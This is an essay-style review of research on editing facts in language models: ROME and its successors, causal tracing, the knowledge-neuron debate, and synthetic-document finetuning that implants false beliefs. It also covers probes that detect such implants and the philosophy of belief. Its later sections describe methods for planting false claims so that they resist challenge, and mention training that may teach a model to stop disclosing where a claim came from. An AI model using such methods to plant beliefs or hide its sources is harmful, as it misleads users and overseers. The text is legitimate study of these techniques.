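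Whether the simple edit succeeded depends on what $(0.8, 0.6)$ stands for. The change to "Rome" is what the researchers wanted if it is the key for "la Tour Eiffel", but damages an unrelated fact if it is the key for Notre-Dame. The numbers are the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for which landmark a key belongs to, where that landmark is, or whether the new answer is true. Researchers could use the same formula to make the model place the tower in Rome, place it in Paris again, or complete the prompt with an unrelated word such as "banana".

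### Where "the fact" comes in

The fact being edited determines which prompts test the edit. Meng and colleagues describe each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, *is located in*, and Paris. For each edit in their test set, CounterFact, they collected two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. An edited model should give the new answer to the paraphrases and keep the old one for the neighbouring subjects.

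On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100 percent of edits and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. The original answer stayed more probable for 75.4 percent of the neighbours, down from 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also succeeded on the edited prompts, but it reduced the figure for neighbours to 40.4 percent. ROME's edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him working with "a fellow physician". It still wrongly gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy, as it had before the edit.

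This is good evidence that ROME changes more than one memorised sentence. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues explain that knowing differs from saying because knowledge of a fact carries over to new contexts. The tests, however, define how far it has to carry. *SCAN* (2026), which proposes a newer editing method, writes the usual test of generality as an average over a set $N(e)$ of prompts that fall within the scope of the edit $e$:

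$$M_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{e,\;p \in N(e)}\; \mathbb{I}\big[\arg\max_o P(o \mid p) = o^*\big].$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the model's most likely answer is the new one, $o^*$, and 0 otherwise. Only $N(e)$ specifies which fact the edit concerns, and people write that set using their understanding of the sentences. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) expands the set by adding questions that follow from an edit by logical rules.

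The editing procedure therefore doesn't presuppose content, and neither does a report that the answer changed on 96 percent of paraphrases. But it does presuppose content to say that the model now answers "Rome" because it stores the false claim that the tower is in Rome. The evidence for that explanation depends on two further claims: that the edit changed the part of the model where the fact was stored, and that what the edit put there behaves like a fact.

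### Editing where the fact is not

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing located many of these facts well outside the layers that editing methods usually change. The researchers edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible increase.

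At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent.

ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible increase at layer 6, so there was hardly any variation for tracing to predict. It also averaged above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance explained by the choice of layer must come from failures at the last one. These figures are better evidence that ROME works at almost any layer than that the choice of layer matters much.

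But the result doesn't depend on ROME's near-perfect scores. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and changed the task to make it more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the right answer, strengthened it, made the model repeat the answer it had given to the noisy prompt, and made it give the right answer despite the noise. Success varied much more in many of these experiments, yet tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variance. It explained the most when the edit had to overcome the noise, which is the task closest to tracing.

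A small sum shows how an edit can work in the wrong place. Imagine that five layers contribute 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1 to the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome". The total is 8, and the third layer contributes half of it. Tracing would point to that layer. Now an edit changes the fifth layer's contribution from 1 to −9. The total falls to −2 and the model answers "Rome", although the third layer still contributes 4 towards "Paris". (Real layers also respond to one another, which the sum ignores.)

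Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, citing evidence that a model's layers can be reordered with little harm. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers does great damage, and say it would therefore be surprising if the layers were so interchangeable.

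"The fact is stored here" has at least three meanings, and it can be true in one sense and false in another. It can mean that a probe could read the fact from this part of the network, that restoring this part's activations brings back the right answer, or that changing this part's weights changes the answer. A successful edit supports only the last meaning. If an edit to the fifth layer in the sum is enough to change the answer, it would still be odd to conclude that the fifth layer had stored "Paris" all along, or that the third layer doesn't store it.

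Defenders of localisation can accept this, because a claim about where models typically recall facts may be true even if tracing can't pick the best layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues themselves say that tracing revealed the role of MLPs at the end of the subject's name, and ROME does work better on average at that position than at others. Researchers have largely accepted the limits of tracing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a network without attention, notes that the places patching identifies aren't always the best ones to edit. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) calls causal tracing imprecise, but says that studies have consistently linked knowledge to MLPs, usually spread across many layers, which is a much weaker claim than that each fact is stored in one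 place.

### Grammar in the same kind of place

ROME grew out of what critics call the knowledge-neuron thesis. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues described MLPs as key-value stores whose keys respond to fairly shallow patterns in text. A year later, Damai Dai and colleagues claimed that a fact such as Canada's capital being Ottawa depends on a few neurons, which are the individual numbers that make up the key in ROME. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues asked whether the methods behind this thesis find anything specific to facts.

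Dai's method scores a neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its normal level $\bar w$ and adding up how strongly the answer's probability $P$ responds:

$$\alpha = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\gamma \bar w)\, d\gamma = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The score is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the neuron were switched off and every other neuron were held fixed. It can be calculated even if the answer is not a fact.

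Niu and colleagues applied the method to BERT with sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be ungrammatical. One neuron appeared in the results for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. Another appeared for 93 percent of pairings with "this" and 75 percent of pairings with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, where the method also locates facts, and measures of how concentrated the results were fell in the same range for grammar and for facts.

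Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less probable. It also affected "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. So the neuron seems to reflect both which words occur together and the rule of grammar. But switching it off changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 percent of cases. An earlier evaluation found that this kind of edit succeeded for facts between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

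ROME reliably changes the answer to the edited prompt, but Niu and colleagues found that its edits often failed on related prompts. After an edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". In larger tests, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer on 96 to 100 percent of the edited prompts. It succeeded on 52 percent of questions that used a related word, such as "linguist" after an edit about "linguistics", and on about 25 percent of reversed questions. For LLaMA-2 7B, these last two rates were somewhat higher, at 58 percent and about 33 percent.

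An edit to grammar was just as narrow. Niu and colleagues changed the verb a model produced after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is". The edited model still used plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers", so it had learned nothing general about agreement. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs don't store knowledge but "token expression patterns", meaning patterns of which words follow which.

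Finding grammar with a method designed for facts doesn't by itself support this conclusion. BERT's number direction is a serious candidate for a representation, and a method that finds both facts and grammatical number might be finding representations of both. The result does undermine any argument from "this method found a few neurons" to "these neurons hold a fact", since the method would have found a few neurons anyway. It also leaves little reason to think that models keep facts in a special kind of store.

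The narrow edits are the better argument. If a state had the content that Rome is the capital of Canada, we would expect it to affect answers about Rome as well as answers about Canada, because the fact is the same in either order. The obvious reply is that Meng and colleagues had warned that ROME's edits work in one direction and that changing both takes two edits. People's recall can be one-way too, as when a student can translate a French word into English but not the reverse. This reply works less well for the toothache example. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for a toothache, for tooth pain and for "odontalgia", so it wasn't missing the vocabulary. It may have learned each association separately. In that case, ROME replaced an association between a name and a word, one of several that together made the model look as if it knew a single fact.

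### Editing outside the test set

Until recently, most studies scored edited models in a way that hid many failures. Suppose an edit should make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married, but the model begins with "Juan". Under *teacher forcing*, the evaluator replaces "Juan" with "Horacio" and asks for the next word. If the model then produces "Coppola", it gets half marks for an answer it would not have given on its own. Many studies also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, so a model could contradict itself after that point without losing marks.

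Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids. They edited models to correct questions they had got wrong, let each model write its own answer until it stopped, and had another language model mark the result. Six editing methods succeeded on 38.5 percent of questions on average, compared with about 96 percent in earlier reports. ROME did better than most:

| Model | ROME, usual scoring (%) | ROME, realistic scoring (%) |
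|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7b | 84.5 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7 | 69.1 |

In one comparison on Llama-3-8b, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 percent when Yang and colleagues let the model finish its answers instead of cutting them short. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The edit had made certain words likely at a certain point but had supplied little to follow them.

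A single edit still worked in most cases. After a thousand edits in a row, ROME's realistic score was 0.1 percent on all three models, and the models failed nearly all the unrelated questions they had previously answered correctly. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study one fact at a time, so this result is a stronger objection to ROME as a tool than as an experiment. The toy matrix shows why the damage accumulates, since each edit moves other keys as well.

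AlphaEdit, a later method, tries to prevent this by allowing only updates that leave the outputs for a chosen set of keys unchanged. The toy edit approaches this result as the number of extra copies of $(0.8, 0.6)$ grows without limit and that key's share of the change shrinks to zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that researchers must estimate the protected set from a finite sample of keys, so edits still affect the protected outputs somewhat, and it cites work that measures how this effect grows over successive edits. Protecting keys also limits the directions available for edits. In two dimensions, protecting one key leaves a single direction, and protecting a second key that isn't a multiple of the first leaves none.

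### "Is" and "is not"

Paraphrases test whether an edited model gives the new answer when it should. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, also tested whether the model gives that answer where it would be wrong. They edited models to say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". In a second test, they inserted "is not English" and then asked what her mother tongue is. The edited model shouldn't answer "English" in either case.

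They tested nine methods derived from ROME. The table gives the results for MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts, on Llama-3-8B. Each figure is the percentage of prompts that the model answered with the word in the edit, such as "English".

| Dataset | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
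| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

On three of the four datasets, the word "not" made surprisingly little difference. On the fourth, shown in the last row, a model edited with "is" rarely gave the new word after "is not", so Liu and colleagues' claim that all the methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong.

ROME's design suggests a reason. Models of this type process text from left to right, so the vector at "Darrieux" can't depend on anything that comes after it. The edited matrix adds the same value at that position whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", and only later steps can reflect the difference. The search for $v^*$ rewards making "English" likely, but it doesn't reward making "English" unlikely after "not". Left-to-right processing may also partly explain why edits do well on paraphrases,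 since rewording the end of a prompt leaves the key at the name unchanged.

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models to judge whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT produced the new answer in 93.4 percent of cases, but its accuracy on the true-or-false questions was only 37.3 percent. The model therefore often completed a sentence with the new answer but labeled the same sentence false, which suggests that an edit can change a model's completions without changing its true-or-false judgments.

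Some of these failures may not be due to the editing methods. Each model had undergone 2,000 edits, enough to do some general damage, and language models can be bad at negation even without edits. If an unedited model continues "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", an edited model that continues it with "English" has made the same mistake about a different language, and the edit was more faithful than its score indicates.

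### Has the edit put the tower in Rome?

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input steers a network's output. They suspect that editing methods also find shortcuts that produce the right word without using its meaning. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that the shortcut in ROME and MEMIT is to draw excessive attention to the edited position, which overrides the original fact without erasing it. Blocking one shared set of weights reduces ROME's success across edits on very different subjects, even if the block is already in place when ROME computes the edit. If this explanation is right, "Paris" is still in the network after the edit, much as the third layer in the sum still contributes 4.

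This matters for content because of how researchers choose $v^*$. In an unedited model, "Colosseum" already produces some value that leads to "Rome", and training shaped the later layers to respond to it. If $v^*$ resembles that value, a defender of content can argue that training gave values of this kind the function of marking places, even though it never paired this one with the Eiffel Tower. On a theory like Shea's, the edited model would then have a state that wrongly represents the tower as being in Rome.

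If $v^*$ instead works through a pathway that real Roman landmarks don't use, Shea's theory offers no such support. The new vector has no useful history of its own, and its pathway doesn't connect it to vectors that have one. Describing it as the false claim that the tower is in Rome would then be at most a gloss in Egan's sense, and not a very helpful one if the model answers "no" when asked whether that claim is true.

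Both kinds of vector could get a perfect score on the edited prompt, so the standard test can't distinguish them. A patching experiment could help by replacing the MLP's output at "Tower" with the value that "Colosseum" produces in an unedited model, then repeating the negated and true-or-false questions. If the patched model made the same mistakes as the edited one, those mistakes would reflect how the model handles locations in general. If it made far fewer, $v^*$ would be doing something that the value for an ordinary Roman landmark doesn't.

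## Testing whether an implanted fact behaves like a belief

Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would change other beliefs to match, such as which country it is in and whether a visitor can walk there from the Louvre. Philosophers call this belief revision and have long argued about how a rational person should do it. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers who edit language models have adopted the same goal. A successful edit should change what follows from the fact and leave everything else alone, but it is often impossible to say what follows.

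### What should change along with the fact

The classical theory of belief revision, from 1985, treats a belief as a sentence that a person either accepts or doesn't. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the person should give up the ones that explain least. Later Bayesian theories express degrees of belief as probabilities that change with new evidence. Hase and colleagues take the Bayesian approach as their gold standard, but it doesn't remove the difficulties.

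One difficulty is that the right conclusion to draw from evidence depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven you have seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. If it turns out to be a green apple, you can be certain that all ravens are black, but the same apple would tell you almost nothing if billions of objects remained. Two people can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Likewise, an edited model's odd answer might follow from its other beliefs rather than from a bad edit. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this.

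Many edits also leave several possible worlds open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, so nobody can say what probability an edited model should give to "Obama is American". Almost any edit that only denies a fact has this problem. For example, an edit on which the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street leaves open where the prime minister lives instead.

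The last difficulty is that an edit typically consists of a bare sentence such as "The Space Needle is in London", with no source or explanation. A person who heard this would want to know whether someone had moved the tower, built a copy or made a joke, because each would lead to different conclusions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, give a more exact account of what is missing. They call the old beliefs that stay fixed during an edit its *deduction anchor*. For example, an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome affects how two old beliefs fit together, that Rome is in Italy and that the tower is in France. Keeping the first fixed puts the tower in Italy, keeping the second fixed puts Rome in France, and keeping both fixed contradicts the edit. Fixing neither doesn't help, because the edit alone contradicts only the belief that the tower is in Paris, so the other two survive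 and together still conflict with it. The edit therefore doesn't determine which old belief to keep, and someone has to choose.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to describe an event instead of stating a fact, for example that engineers took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome. This description makes it obvious that Rome is still in Italy. When they put such descriptions in the prompt of an unedited model, it answered related questions with more certainty than when they gave it only the fact.

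### An artificial world with known answers

Hase and colleagues avoided these problems by building a world simple enough that they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and other entities from the database Wikidata and generated sentences in a fixed form, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some properties depended on others; a person's occupation, for example, depended on their school. The sentences were noisy, so two of them might list different schools for the same person. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 204 million tokens of this text, and it memorised over 90 percent of the 100,000 facts.

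The correct probabilities come from a Bayesian model fitted to the same sentences. It counts each possible answer once to begin with and adds one for every sentence that gives that answer. If there are $K$ possible schools, and $n_o$ of the $N$ sentences about a person's education name school $o$, then

$$p(o) = \frac{1+n_o}{K+N}.$$

Suppose there are three schools and ten sentences about Arthur Green's education. Eight of the sentences name the law school, two name the music school and none name the architecture school. The architecture school then has a probability of 1/13, or about 0.08. An edit counts as many extra sentences naming the architecture school. With 1,000 of them, its probability rises to 1001/1013, or about 0.99.

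The occupation should then follow from the school:

$$p(\text{architect}) = \sum_{o} p(\text{architect} \mid o)\,p(o).$$

If 80 percent of architecture graduates are architects and the edit raises the probability that Green graduated from architecture school to 1, the probability that Green is an architect should move to 0.8. A model that gives 0.15 both before and after the edit is off by 0.65. If the edit left a 5 percent chance that Green went to a school where only 15 percent of graduates become architects, the target would fall to $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.15$, or about 0.77.

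Hase and colleagues edited the model with brief further training that could only add a rank-one matrix to the MLP matrices of the type ROME changes. They cite evidence that this works about as well as ROME. The table covers the edits that should have changed the answer to a second question about the same person or thing. "Error" is the average distance from the Bayesian probability.

| Question | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Error before | Error after |
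|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact (e.g. Green's school) | 90 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| What depends on it (e.g. Green's occupation) | 97 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited property of someone else | 91 | 90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent property of someone else | 98 | 98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The correct answer had changed in all of these cases, so a model that kept its old answers would score zero. The fall from 97 to 1 percent therefore seems to show that the edit changed only the sentence it targeted, not that it damaged the model. In one example, the model gave a high probability to the edited sentence about a woman's university but not to the same sentence followed by "is true".

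I would not, however, read the 1 percent as a verdict on editing alone.

The error on dependent facts was already 0.34 before the edit, so the model had memorised the facts without getting the probabilities right. It may never have learned that schools predict occupations, in which case no editing method could have made it draw the inference. The Bayesian standard also suits the artificial world better than ours, because in the artificial world a sentence about someone's occupation is a random draw that depends only on their school. In one test case, the Bayesian model required Grace Stone Coates's occupation to change from film producer to politician when her university changed. A real reader who had often seen her described as a film producer would not draw that conclusion.

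Hase and colleagues also suggest why editing might fail even in a better model. The text a model trains on doesn't change, so training never requires it to revise one claim in light of another. Editing the model by training it for a few more steps on a single sentence is just more next-token prediction, and there is little reason to expect this to trigger a revision process the model never learned.

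### Training on documents about a false world

Another approach is to train the model on a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, start from a detailed description of a world in which some false claim is true. A language model lists the kinds of document that might mention the claim in such a world, then plans, writes and revises documents of those kinds. The researchers then fine-tune the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were ordinary text from the internet. One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

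Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, but add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Whether a model meets this standard can depend on which contexts are tested, as the gravity example shows. After the training, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the square law when the researchers described both laws and asked which was more likely to be true. Across all the claims, this test was the hardest to pass, and scores on it fell as the claims became less plausible.

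### How deep the belief goes

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used such checks to measure *belief depth*, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were about earlier events or were plausible-sounding technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, as the cube law does.

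They compared synthetic documents with persuasive prompts, using the best of twenty for each claim, and with AlphaEdit, the successor to ROME that protects a chosen set of keys. AlphaEdit needs single-sentence facts, so they had to split each description of a false world into many edits, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved the claim only indirectly. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes software for an oven, and might budget more for repairs when it estimates a bakery's equipment costs. Another language model judged which version of the facts each answer fitted, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on most claims. AlphaEdit often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others.

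In one robustness test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often dropped the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, except for some of the blatant falsehoods. More reasoning made little difference. In one case, Qwen3-32B mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

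Keeping the claim may not be the better sign of belief. A rational person who learns that someone has recently fed them a falsehood should become less confident, so a perfect score on this test would show a failure to revise beliefs. The fairest comparison is with how firmly the same model holds a similarly obscure true fact under the same pressure. Similarly, the failure of the cube law counts partly in favour of belief, because a system whose beliefs support one another should resist a claim that conflicts with most of physics more than a claim about a golfer's career. But the large amount of text that contradicts the cube law would also explain the resistance.

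Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with a truth probe trained on general knowledge. Except for blatant falsehoods, the probe tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for models given the claims in a prompt, which stopped asserting them under pressure. The probe may have detected what the prompt treated as true, much as earlier probes detected the opinions of a character called Alice.

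They therefore tried to train a probe to detect the implants. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 claims and used it to classify the remaining one. Because some implants were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which claims came from synthetic documents. It still detected most of the false ones, but among the claims implanted with documents, it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

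Slocum and colleagues point out that when a probe flags an implanted claim, the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve it. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The probe also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. This is more interesting because it suggests that the model may treat some implanted claims as suppositions.

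Training on such documents also leaves traces in a model's activations, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds by comparing activations before and after training. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that training an 8B model on documents claiming that mathematical results depend on location lowered a truth probe's score for true statements from 0.90 to 0.70, but hardly changed its score for false ones. The true statements included "The Great Wall of China is in China", which the claim about mathematics gives no reason to doubt.

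### Beliefs that come and go with the prompt

A follow-up from 2026 makes it harder to say what training on documents implants. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a labelled field of its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false claims, and each document came after a field containing its claim. They tested the model on claims it had never seen. An answer counted only if it followed the claim and the model never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

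On simple questions, Qwen3-8B met this standard 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims, and 86 percent after training on 10,000. On some indirect questions, it did almost as well as models trained on documents about a single claim, but it backed down more easily when challenged. Further training that penalised any mention of the prompt improved the scores, though Sutradhar and Roger warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

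Behaviour couldn't settle the matter, so they used the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into the words it makes more likely in the output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model answered. For a false claim in the field, the signal was strong in the original model. In the trained model, it was about as weak as for a true claim. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, but weaker evidence of belief, since a model that never assessed the claim would give the same reading.

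Sutradhar and Roger chose a training setting at which the model accepted a claim only when it was in the field. With the same weights, the model can therefore treat Jupiter's Great Red Spot as having vanished in one conversation and as still there in the next. The weights acquired a general tendency to rely on whatever the field contains. Each claim reaches the network through the prompt, so any state that represents it must be an activation. A high score for belief therefore doesn't prove that anyone has put a fact into the weights.

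### Stored or enacted

Some people doubt that facts are stored in the weights at all. The ICLR blog post *A Philosophy of Model Editing* claims that "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." On this view, a network's knowledge that Rome is the capital of Italy comes from its layers reliably turning questions about Italy's capital into activations that lead to "Rome", and no part of the network holds the sentence itself. Editing redirects some of the many paths to that answer but rarely blocks them all, so forgetting is closer to suppression than deletion.

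This fits several results on ROME, such as edits that fail when someone reverses the question. It also helps correct the idea that a model keeps each fact in its own separate place. But "stored" and "enacted" are less opposed than they sound. A compressed photograph contains no list of pixels, and software has to compute them each time someone opens the file, yet we naturally say that the file stores the picture. Similarly, an idle model's weights determine what it would answer, which is all many people mean by storage.

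Enactment does not count against content. Some philosophers think that a person's belief is a set of dispositions to act, speak and reason in certain ways, with no inner sentence behind them, yet they still hold that the belief can be true or false. The enacted view does challenge the inference that content has a particular location, because if many paths produce an answer together, there may be no single internal state that carries the content.

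### Content or a broader disposition

The best argument for content from these experiments is that the successful answers, on subjects as different as oven software, safety rules and a repair budget, would all be right if cakes baked at 450°F. These subjects share few words and the answers have little else in common, so it is hard to describe the pattern without mentioning that condition.

The argument is stronger here than it was for grammatical number in BERT. In that case, a defender of the functional reading could point to a correlation between the internal state and the subject's actual number. With an implanted falsehood, there is no fact about cakes for the state to correlate with. The defender can still point to the training documents, which contained the claim, but the model's answers go beyond repeating them. The explanation must therefore also include how the new state feeds into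 processes that the original training shaped for temperatures, ovens and costs. On a theory like Shea's, that original training can also make the implanted claim a misrepresentation, as it could for a ROME edit that reuses the kind of value Roman landmarks produce.

The opposing argument is that the 40,000 documents may have taught the model many separate answers rather than one belief. The descriptions of the false worlds included some of their implications, and Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a main reason why the claims generalised so well. Training this broad could teach a model to answer many questions as if cakes bake at 450°F without giving it a central state with that content. If so, the effect should weaken as questions become less like the training text, even when the inference is short. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* similarly reports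 that when models were trained on political conversations, the shift in their views faded with distance from the original topics, although it still affected a separate test of gender bias.

Wide generalisation can't show that a model believes an implanted fact, even if the model has a state with the right content. An actor, or a student told to assume that gravity follows a cube law, also works out what follows. Belief and supposition can share the same content, and so lead to the same estimate of a bakery's budget. Prompted models passed the tests of generality this way, then dropped the claim when someone objected. Generality is therefore better evidence of content than of belief, while resistance to challenge mainly helps show whether the model is doing more than supposing the claim.

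A stronger test of content would implant two claims through separate sets of documents and ask a question that requires both. One set might say that cakes bake at 450°F, and the other that the ovens of an invented bakery reach only 400°F. No document would connect the two claims, so if the model concluded that the bakery can't bake cakes properly, it could not have learned that answer from either set. This would be strong evidence against the view that the model had only learned a collection of answers. A defender of the functional reading could still say that existing machinery had combined two new states, but would have to explain why the states combine in the way the two claims logically do.

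## Whether the results require a subject who knows

Even if a model passed that test, this would not settle whether the model itself believes anything about the invented bakery. There is a short argument that no result from probing, patching or editing could settle it:

1. These results are about parts of a network, such as a vector, a direction or a weight matrix.
2. Knowing and believing belong to a whole, as when a person knows something.
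3. A statement about a part doesn't entail that the whole knows or believes anything.
4. So none of these results entails that anyone knows or believes anything.

The second premise has a well-known source in the philosophy of neuroscience. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to scientists who wrote that the brain, or one half of it, believes, guesses or decides. They called this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. People need brains to believe things, but it doesn't follow that their brains believe things, just as it doesn't follow that leg muscles walk because people need them to walk. Bennett and Hacker drew on Wittgenstein's remark that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. They concluded that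 "the brain believes" is meaningless rather than false.

Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers they criticised, replied that he had himself distinguished the personal level from the subpersonal one in 1969, and that one can accept the distinction and still use psychological words for parts. Some parts of a brain do things that partly resemble guessing or deciding. Describing them in a weakened version of those words lets scientists explain a clever whole by its less clever parts, and those by still simpler ones, until they reach parts that a simple machine could replace. Dennett judges such descriptions by whether they explain anything, and he thinks philosophers can't rule them out by consulting their own sense of how people use "believe".

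Dennett seems right about scientific usage, but the argument above doesn't depend on the claim that such talk is meaningless. Harding's restriction to subpersonal representations already allows a vector to have content without anyone having a belief.

Given a theory of belief, results about a network's parts could still be evidence that a model believes something. No statement about a blood sample entails that the patient is ill, but doctors diagnose illnesses from blood tests because they have a theory that connects the two. The first premise also doesn't cover the tests of belief depth, which examined what whole models said and did. Those tests need a theory of belief too, since an actor could pass many of them without holding the belief.

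### Two models that answer alike

Suppose two chatbots give the same answers to every question. Both say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, infer that it is in France, and correct people who place it in Rome. In the first, researchers find an internal mark of truth that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards, but they find no such mark in the second, however long they look.

A representationalist about belief, such as Fodor, holds that believing something means having an internal representation with that content which plays the role of a belief in reasoning and action. This goes further than the representational reading, on which some states have content but need not be beliefs. The first chatbot qualifies, because the mark separates the sentences it relies on from those it merely processes. The second might also qualify, because even without a general mark of truth, it could have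 a state for the tower's location that it uses whenever the location matters. If researchers showed that it had no such state, a representationalist would conclude that it has no belief about the tower, whatever it says.

Dispositionalists such as Gilbert Ryle and Eric Schwitzgebel hold that believing the tower is in Paris consists in being disposed to say so, reason from it, act on it and perhaps feel surprised if it turns out to be false. The two chatbots have the same dispositions to answer, so either both believe it or neither does. If felt surprise is essential to belief, perhaps neither does.

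Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. A good interpretation assigns beliefs and goals together, so that most of what the system does makes sense. An interpretationist would normally reach the same verdict on both chatbots, because they behave the same way.

| Theory of belief | First chatbot | Second chatbot | What internal evidence is worth |
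|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalist | Believes | Believes only if another state plays the same role | It can decide the question |
| Dispositionalist | Believes if its dispositions are right | Same verdict | It helps predict untested answers |
| Interpretationist | Believes if that makes the best sense of its behaviour | Same verdict | It helps choose between interpretations that fit the observed behaviour |

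In practice, researchers can never observe every answer. If they have tried a million questions, the mark gives them a reason to expect the first chatbot to stay consistent on the next million, and they have no such reason for the second. Internal evidence is therefore useful even to a dispositionalist, but only for predicting behaviour. If the researchers somehow knew that the chatbots agreed on every possible question, a dispositionalist would learn nothing more about belief from the mark.

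Someone might object that the chatbots differ in one disposition, because pushing the mark towards "false" would change the first chatbot's answers, and the second has no mark. But brain surgery could also change what a person says about the Eiffel Tower, and we don't normally count her response to surgery among the dispositions that make up her belief.

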